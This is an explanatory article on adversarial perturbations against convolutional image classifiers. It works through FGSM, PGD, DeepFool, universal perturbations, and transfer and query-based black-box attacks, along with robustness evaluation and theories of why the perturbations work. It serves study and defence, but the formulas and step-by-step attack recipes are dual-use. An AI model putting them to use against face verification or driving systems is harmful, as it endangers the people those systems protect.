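# Why convolutional networks misread slightly altered images, and what this means for face verification and autonomous driving

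## What a small adversarial perturbation is

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". These networks took over much of image recognition after 2012. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) list car autopilots, face recognition at cash machines and face unlocking on phones among the technology's uses. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to an image to cause a network to give a wrong output. The change can be very small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels "panda" until it is slightly altered, although a person would see the two versions as the same picture.

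Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples and how dangerous they are. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists several rival explanations, including the nearly linear behaviour of networks, their reliance on patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. The dispute about danger is over how far laboratory results apply to real systems. An attacker who targets a single undefended network nearly always succeeds, but in a face verification system or a moving car the network is one of many parts, and tests of whole systems give more reason to doubt that an attack would work.

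### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image 224 pixels square, a common input size, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

The first layer of the network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the results. Princeton University's *Convolutional Nets* gives a hand-made 3×3 filter with 1s down the left column, 0s down the middle and −1s down the right. Over an even patch where every pixel value is 100, the sum is 300 − 300 = 0. Over a vertical edge, with 200s on the left and 50s on the right, it is 600 − 150 = 450. The filter responds to vertical edges, and the grid of its outputs, called a feature map, shows where they are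 in the image. The network uses the same nine weights at every position, so the filter can detect an edge wherever it appears. In practice, training sets the weights through repeated small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on labelled images.

A layer has many such filters. The sums then go through a non-linear step, which often replaces negative numbers with zero. A pooling step frequently follows, keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps, and so on, with the maps getting smaller and the patterns more abstract. The last layer gives one number per class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, with 1,000 outputs, one for each class of the ImageNet recognition contest.

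Those final numbers are the class scores. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck" become roughly 72%, 27% and 1%. The predicted label is the one with the highest score. Taking 0.6 off the "cat" score and adding 0.6 to the "dog" score is enough to change the label from "cat" to "dog".

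Which pixels would do that? The whole network, as Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* points out, is a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. So for each of the 150,528 input numbers one can ask how fast the "cat" score rises or falls as that number goes up. The full list of answers is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Near a given image I₀, Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score as

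S(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the gradient at I₀ and b a constant. One backward pass through the network yields all of w at once. Training uses the same routine, except that training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the thing to adjust. Simonyan and colleagues wanted the gradient for a harmless purpose, to map which parts of a photograph mattered most for its label. But a list of the pixels that move the score most for the least change is also what an attacker needs.

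### How small is small

Write x for the image, c* for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for each number in x. Salvatore and colleagues give the standard definition. An attack succeeds if the network's most probable label for x + δ is something other than c*, while

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a whole list of changes as one number, and the subscript p indicates which norm is used. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

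Most of the research measures perturbations with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For example, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) has an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5.

The usual limit on perturbations to images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The limit is a fraction because pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, each value may rise or fall by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image at the same time and choose the direction of each change separately.

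An L2 limit restricts the total size of a perturbation but not how it is distributed across the image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used an L2 limit of 2,000, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, for photographs whose own L2 norm averages about 50,000. A perturbation of that size could change each of an image's 150,528 values by about five levels, or switch about twenty pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. The paper's L-infinity limit of 10 would rule out the second change. A value of ε therefore has to be read together with its norm and pixel scale.

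### The finding of 2013

The effect became widely known through *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2014), whose results date from 2013. It was the second of two oddities the paper describes; the first concerned what individual units inside a network represent. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) also cites 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues alongside the Szegedy paper.

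*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) describes a search for blind spots in several kinds of model. The models for handwritten digits, from the MNIST dataset, were simple fully connected networks and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. The models for photographs were AlexNet, the convolutional network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and a network of about a billion parameters that had learned without labels from about ten million YouTube images. The researchers used an optimisation routine, rather than random noise, to find a very small change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. After one such change, AlexNet labelled a picture of a dog "ostrich". According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the human eye could not tell the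 altered ImageNet images from the originals.

An image and its perturbed copy could look the same to a person but get unrelated labels. This was surprising because the networks did very well on test images that weren't in their training data, which suggested that they had learned roughly what the labels mean. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, recall that vision researchers were also coming to hold a more specific belief, that the distance between two images in a network's internal features approximates how different they look to a person.

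Two further results made it hard to dismiss the errors as accidents of one training run. Networks with a different architecture, or trained on a different subset of the data, often misclassified the same altered images. Shallow softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, was also vulnerable, so depth and convolution cannot fully explain the errors.

### Quasi-imperceptible

These perturbations are often called "imperceptible", which is accurate for some budgets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the weaker term "quasi-imperceptible" for their universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that cause errors on most images. Akhtar and colleagues define quasi-imperceptible perturbations as ones that slightly impair the image, in contrast to changes that nobody can perceive. A person will hardly notice such a change in passing but may well find it when looking for it.

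*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of how well people notice perturbations. After seeing examples of altered and unaltered pictures, 330 people each judged 50 bird photographs. They recognised the alteration more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and in a majority of cases at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. Four out of five photographs were perturbed, so a tendency to answer "altered" would have raised scores, but it would also have raised them at 1/255 and 2/255, where they stayed low.

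In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 participants saw the original and perturbed images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (not visible) through 2 (visible but not annoying) to 3 (annoying). Average ratings stayed below 2 for changes of up to eight levels and rose above 2.5 at sixteen and thirty-two. The usual 8/255 is therefore visible to people looking for it but unlikely to bother anyone else. Whether people can see a change of 4/255 is more contested. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which perturbs personal photographs to stop image generators from imitating them, calls changes of that size imperceptible, but the viewers of the bird photographs did better than that would suggest.

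Even a very small budget can defeat an undefended network. In the same 2025 work on bird photographs, an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used convolutional design, labelled 73.7% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.15% when attacked with a budget of 1/255, which changes each pixel value by at most one level. Larger, more visible budgets matter mainly for networks trained to resist attack. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against such networks.

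### Noise, corruption and patches

Random noise of the same size is mostly harmless. A linear classifier with d input numbers changes its label when the gap g between its two highest scores closes. The shortest way to close the gap is to move the image along the gap's gradient w, which takes a distance of g/‖w‖. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so only about 1/√d of a step in that direction counts towards closing the gap. Noise therefore has to be about √d times as large, in the L2 norm, to change the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this result to non-linear classifiers, provided that the boundary between classes is not too sharply curved. For 150,528 inputs, √d is about 388, so a perturbation can be hundreds of times smaller than the noise needed to change the label. According to Franceschi, this explains why it can escape notice.

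Ordinary corruption, such as blur, JPEG compression or resizing, can alter an image far more than an 8/255 perturbation does and can reduce a network's accuracy, but nobody chooses it using the network's weights. It can also disrupt a perturbation already in the image, so researchers often apply it to perturbed images to test whether the perturbation still causes an error.

An adversarial patch is deliberate, like a small perturbation, but it is not concealed. It covers a limited area, such as a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker may change pixel values by any amount. The definition with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε does not cover patches, so Akhtar and colleagues add a broader one, in which the altered image may be any image for which people would still accept the original label. A system may withstand one kind of attack and fail against the other, so results for patches and small perturbations are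 not interchangeable.

### What the attacker knows, and robust accuracy

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights, but may still be able to send images to the model and study the labels or confidence scores it returns. The attacker may also compute a perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it working on the target too, which is called transfer. Akhtar and colleagues separately distinguish digital attacks, where the attacker edits the image data the model receives, from physical attacks, where the attacker can only change the scene in front of the camera. The 2013 attacks were digital, and they were white-box except in the tests on other networks.

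The standard measure of resistance is robust accuracy, ideally the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Testing every perturbation is impossible in practice. Even a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels square, has 3,072 values, and shifting each by a whole number of levels, up to eight either way, gives about 17 to the power of 3,072 candidates. Evaluators instead run several strong attacks and count an image as robust if they all fail. They commonly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of the four does not use gradients, so a network cannot pass merely because its gradients are hard to exploit.

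A successful attack proves that a network has a weakness, but a failed attack does not prove that it has none, because a better search might find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as Salvatore and colleagues note, and stronger attacks can only lower it. A measurement of 0% is exact, since accuracy cannot go any lower. One standard convolutional network in their study classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0%.

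## How the perturbations are computed

To attack an image classifier, an attacker searches within the perturbation budget for an image that the network labels wrongly. The attacker usually measures progress by how much the cross-entropy loss rises, which is the same loss that training lowers. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.33 when that probability is 72% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

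The 2013 researchers used a general-purpose optimiser for this search, which was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network. The methods that replaced it use the gradient more directly.

### One step along the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

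x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attack needs one backward pass, to compute this gradient. The sign function then reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every value in the image moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however small its gradient. The L-infinity limit allows this because it restricts only the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

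For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation. The paper argues that it often works because such networks respond almost linearly to small changes. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, the perturbation changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, gave to a photograph. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

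An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t can instead subtract ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) from the image x. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that this is one step of gradient descent on the loss for t.

The weakness of a single step is that the gradient describes the slope at the original image, which may be quite different from the slope at the end of a long step. Akhtar and Mian cite ImageNet tests in which the error rate under FGSM was between 63% and 69% for every budget from 2 to 32 pixel levels, so increasing the budget sixteenfold helped the attacker very little. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool a network on every image even with a very large ε.

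### Many small steps

The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget if a step leaves it. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each value to within the limit of its original. For example, if a red value starts at 120, the limit is eight levels and the step size is two, four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would make it 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 126. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful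 evaluators repeat it from several.

The extra steps matter most against networks that are hard to attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on perturbed images, a defence known as adversarial training. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With perturbations limited to eight levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

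To test how much the result of projected gradient descent (PGD) depends on its starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The experiment used only cross-entropy loss, and the choice of loss later turned out to be one of PGD's weaknesses.

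### The distance to the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD set a maximum perturbation size and look within that limit for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and one score, f(x) = w·x + b, and chooses the class by the sign of f. The boundary between the classes is where f(x) = 0. By the same rule as for the gap between two class scores, the L2 distance to it is

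|f(x)| / ‖w‖,

and the perturbation that reaches it is r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

Suppose the classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 receives a two-pixel image, x = (0.6, 0.8). The score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1, so the image is labeled positive. The weights (3, 4) have norm 5, so the image is 1/5 = 0.2 from the boundary. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −(1/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16), which moves the image to (0.48, 0.64), where the score is exactly 0. DeepFool then multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the label.

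FGSM would change both pixels by the same amount, ε, which lowers the score by 7ε. The image therefore reaches the boundary at ε = 1/7, or about 0.143. This is smaller than DeepFool's largest pixel change, 0.16, but FGSM's perturbation has a slightly larger L2 norm, about 0.202 compared with 0.2. FGSM's perturbation is the smallest that reaches the boundary when measured by the largest pixel change, while DeepFool's is the smallest in L2 norm.

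The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, so DeepFool estimates the distance to it by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current image. The weights of this approximation are the gradient, which makes the estimated distance |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. DeepFool moves the image by that distance, computes a new approximation there, and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, it estimates the distance to each rival label's boundary by dividing the gap between the current and rival labels' scores by the norm of the difference between their gradients, then moves the image toward the nearest boundary. The method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

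On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, and measured the result in L2, which isn't the norm FGSM is designed for. The 2013 optimiser is a fairer comparison. On a CIFAR-10 network, the two methods produced perturbations of almost the same size, 2.3% of the image's norm for DeepFool and 2.4% for the optimiser. DeepFool took about a second per image, while the optimiser took more than 50.

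### One perturbation for many images

All these methods start afresh for each image. A universal perturbation, v, has to work on most images at once. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds it up from DeepFool's small changes:

1. Start with v = 0 and a sample of images.
2. Take the next image xᵢ. If the network already labels xᵢ + v differently from xᵢ, go on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes xᵢ + v across a boundary, and add that change to v.
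4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back. For an L-infinity limit this means clipping each entry, and for an L2 limit, shrinking the whole of v.
5. Go through the sample again until v changes the labels of a large enough share of it.

The researchers computed a perturbation for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class. They then added each perturbation to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which they had not used to compute it. The table gives the fooling rates on the validation images for the two budgets, both on the 0-to-255 scale.

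| Network | L-infinity limit of 10 | L2 limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right, so it differs from an error rate. CaffeNet mislabels 42.6% of unperturbed validation images, according to the DeepFool paper, and an attacker gains little by changing a label that is already wrong. Even with such changes counted, a random perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

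A universal perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images. The researchers suggest that one perturbation works on so many images because the decision boundaries near different images have related orientations. Shuffling the sample produced clearly different perturbations for the same network, so a defender can't simply filter out a known pattern. Further training of VGG-F on images with universal perturbations added reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%, and a second round brought no more improvement.

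PGD can also produce universal perturbations. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) looked for a single δ within the budget that minimises the average loss for a chosen target label over a batch of images. These perturbations were less sensitive to position than image-specific ones. Shifting an image-specific perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success rate to chance, while the universal ones kept some of their effect.

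### Attacks without the weights

All the methods described so far need the model's gradient, and therefore its weights. An attacker without the weights can compute perturbations on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the target. The attacker does not have to query the target beforehand, but needs a good substitute, which usually means having similar training data and the computing power to train on it. If suitable labelled images are scarce, the attacker can use the target's predictions as labels, but this takes many queries.

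The choice of substitute network strongly affects how well an attack works. The robustly trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven-step PGD with full access to the network, and to 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on a separately trained copy. When they were computed on a substitute with the same architecture but trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%.

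Ordinary networks are easier to fool. Under the L-infinity limit, the universal perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed 53.6% to 73.5% of labels on the other five networks in the table, while the one computed for GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% to 46.2%. These figures count any change of label, and forcing a particular wrong label is harder. Park and colleagues counted only cases where the target network output the chosen label, and found that universal perturbations transferred considerably less well than image-specific ones.

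The other black-box method is to query the target model repeatedly. If the model returns scores, an attacker could in principle estimate the gradient by changing one input number slightly at a time, but for a 224-pixel colour image that takes more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Random search needs fewer queries. The Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed square blocks of the image and keeps only the changes that move the scores toward a misclassification, without estimating a gradient. Croce and Hein (2020) allow it 5,000 queries per image in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

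If the model returns only a label, the search has less information to guide it. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for this case, follows the decision boundary by checking which side each trial input falls on. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that it was nearly as effective as the Square Attack against two network-traffic classifiers built from decision trees, though results on tabular data may not carry over to images.

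Query attacks need no training data or substitute model, but they take thousands of attempts on the same image. An operator can hinder them by limiting attempts or watching for near-identical inputs. Transfer attacks avoid these repeated attempts, but the attacker cannot know beforehand whether the perturbation will work.

### Why evaluators use several attacks

Researchers testing a defence have full access to the network, and for some years most of them ran PGD. Many published robustness figures were too high as a result. Croce and Hein identify two causes in PGD itself.

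PGD uses a fixed step size, α. If α is too large, the search jumps back and forth across good solutions, and if it is too small, the search may not get far enough. A pixel value can move by at most kα in k steps, so when kα is less than the perturbation budget ε, a search that starts from the original image can't use the whole budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports a case where PGD was weaker than FGSM with steps of 0.01 and overtook it only with steps of 0.05 or more. The paper attributes this to the way its tabular data are scaled.

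The other cause is the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives an image scores of 5, 4 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "truck", multiplying all its scores by 1,000 leaves every image's label unchanged but lowers the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer stores as zero. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network is hard to attack only because its gradients are useless. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under a gradient attack on cross-entropy but only 40.22% when they added other attacks.

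Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. They subtract the highest score among the wrong labels from the correct label's score, divide by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and negate the result. If the correct label scores 5 and the others score 4 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. Their attack, Auto-PGD, also sets the step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or the highest loss has stopped rising. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

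AutoAttack combines four attacks because different defences stop different attacks. Two use Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, the Square Attack, does not use gradients. Against one CIFAR-10 network with 79.28% accuracy on unaltered images, FAB failed every time, the better Auto-PGD attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and the Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four together reduced it to 18.50%.

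Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers, excluding defences with a random component. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks and thirty for 8, and one defence for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD's estimate was therefore nearly right for that network, but much too high for many whose defences made gradients harder to use.

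AutoAttack has since become the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. Its inventors recommended it as a minimum test. Because its settings are fixed, it can miss a weakness specific to a new defence. The checklist that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites also includes adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence.

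Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that testing with PGD alone still overstates robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with one method has 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under fifty steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Adding steps doesn't necessarily reveal this gap. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that going from 40 steps to 1,000 lowered a network's accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%, and takes this as a sign that the attack has reached its full strength. That may be true, but Croce and Hein had shown that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off at a poor solution, so the plateau is weak evidence unless a different kind of attack supports it. *MemLoss* does use AutoAttack for its main results.

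A more telling check is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a worse result suggests gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this comparison and runs it before the main test. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tests the attacks themselves. Its benchmark, AttackBench, gives each attack the same number of passes through the network and ranks the attacks by how close they come to the smallest known perturbation.

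Weaker tests persist partly because they take less computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 for this reason. It reports accuracies about 0.5% above the RobustBench figures, which is a small difference if the networks are ordinary adversarially trained ones. AutoAttack can also be too strong to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers, most of them without robust training, and AutoAttack brought nearly all of those without it below 10% accuracy. The study used FGSM and PGD instead to keep differences between the networks visible.

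Even a reliable attack measures accuracy at only one perturbation budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny clothing pictures, one with perturbations of up to 0.1 and the other with perturbations of up to 0.2. Under PGD at 0.1, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 73.0% and 75.3%. At 0.2, the first fell to 8.35% while the second kept 68.24%. The study was small and did not run AutoAttack, which might have lowered both figures, but the choice of attack alone is unlikely to explain a gap of sixty points. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines, in larger comparisons, how the ranking of networks shifts as the budget grows.

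## The view that many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. In a linear model with enough inputs, many tiny changes to the inputs add up to one large change in the output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) came out of this theory. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite in 2013: that the altered images lie in tiny pockets of input space, spread as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, and that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes such pockets possible.

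### Adding up the pixels

Take a linear classifier with the score w·x. An attacker adds a perturbation η, no entry of which may exceed ε in size, so the score changes by w·η. Each pixel's contribution, wᵢηᵢ, is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε. The best choice is therefore η = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m the average absolute weight. If ε and m stay the same, the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

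Suppose an image has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by one level out of 255, or about 0.0039. Each change then contributes only 0.000039 to the score, but the total is 5.9, far more than the gap of 1 between a "cat" score of 5 and a "dog" score of 4. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and the same weights, the total would be 0.12.

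The same sum shows why random noise of equal size is mostly harmless. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one level, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a typical size of 0.0039 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation moves the score 388 times as far.

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because nearly linear functions are easier to train. ReLU, the usual non-linear step, leaves positive numbers unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that a perturbation designed for a linear model should work against deep networks too. With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised a linear model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and a deep network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images. When the researchers changed one digit's image steadily along the FGSM direction,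 the class scores followed almost straight line segments. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the view that misread images lie in tiny pockets.

Another of their experiments separates the direction of a perturbation from its size. The same kind of network, trained on digits with random changes of ±ε, still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM. Training on FGSM images reduced this to 17.9%.

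The theory also offers a reason for transfer. Networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is partly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested them on a model with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a network built from strongly non-linear units, which respond only near a particular point in input space. The researchers acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

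This view does not imply that fragility is unavoidable. A network with a hidden layer can in principle keep its output constant around each training image, which a linear model cannot do while still telling the images apart. But such networks are hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough non-linearity to resist the attack, and all of them had high error even on their training data.

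### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the calculation ignores how the ordinary score, w·x, also grows with the number of pixels, just as the perturbation's effect, w·η, does. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gave 51 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the norm of the images, so the perturbation was just as visible in the large digits as in the small ones.

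This shows that adding pixels does not by itself increase the perturbation's effect relative to the ordinary score, w·x. Enlarging an image adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, so w·x grew as fast as the perturbation's effect. If the extra inputs varied independently and the weights were not matched to them, their contributions to w·x would partly cancel, as random noise does, and w·x would grow only with √n. The perturbation's effect would then grow faster than w·x as n increased.

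Tanay and Griffin sharpened the objection with a toy problem, which showed that a linear model can have 10,000 inputs and still have no adversarial examples. They generated images 100 pixels square whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey, and a person would then also hesitate between the classes.

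Another explanation starts from the fact that natural images don't fill the input space. Suppose each image has two pixels. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. Classifiers with the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both separate the classes correctly. The first classifier's boundary is at a distance of 1 from each image, but the second's is tilted so that it is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away. The shortest way across the tilted boundary is to change almost nothing but the second pixel, which carries no information about the class.

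Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the simplest sensible classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer. Its weights point from one average image to the other. The deviation angle, δ, is the angle between those weights and the weights of the classifier under study. If the boundary passes midway between two averages that are a distance D apart, its distance from each average is

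(D/2) · cos δ.

In the two-pixel example, D is 2 and δ is about 84°. Tilting the boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. If the data's variance along one direction is a millionth of its variance along another, increasing the boundary's tilt towards the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt in trained classifiers to overfitting, in which a model uses accidental details to fit awkward training images. They trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages such fitting. The deviation angle was about 4° under the strongest penalty and 83° under the weakest. By the formula, that difference brings the boundary about eight times as close. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. As the penalty weakened, the perturbations stopped resembling an average 3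 minus an average 7 and came to look like the faint, fine-grained noise that fools GoogLeNet.

That resemblance is the main evidence for extending the account to deep networks, and Tanay and Griffin call the extension a hypothesis. One of their results also complicates the link with overfitting, because it suggests that a severely tilted classifier can still be accurate on test data. After they rescaled the pixels to a common range of variation, the best-tuned classifier misclassified only 1.2% of test digits, yet its deviation angle was about 86°.

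The two accounts are more similar than the dispute suggests. The tilted classifier in the example is itself linear, and its fragility comes from the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues describe. Tilting raised the sum of its absolute weights from 1 to 11 without changing the score of any natural image. Tanay and Griffin add the condition that the weights must be large in directions where natural images hardly vary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along those directions.

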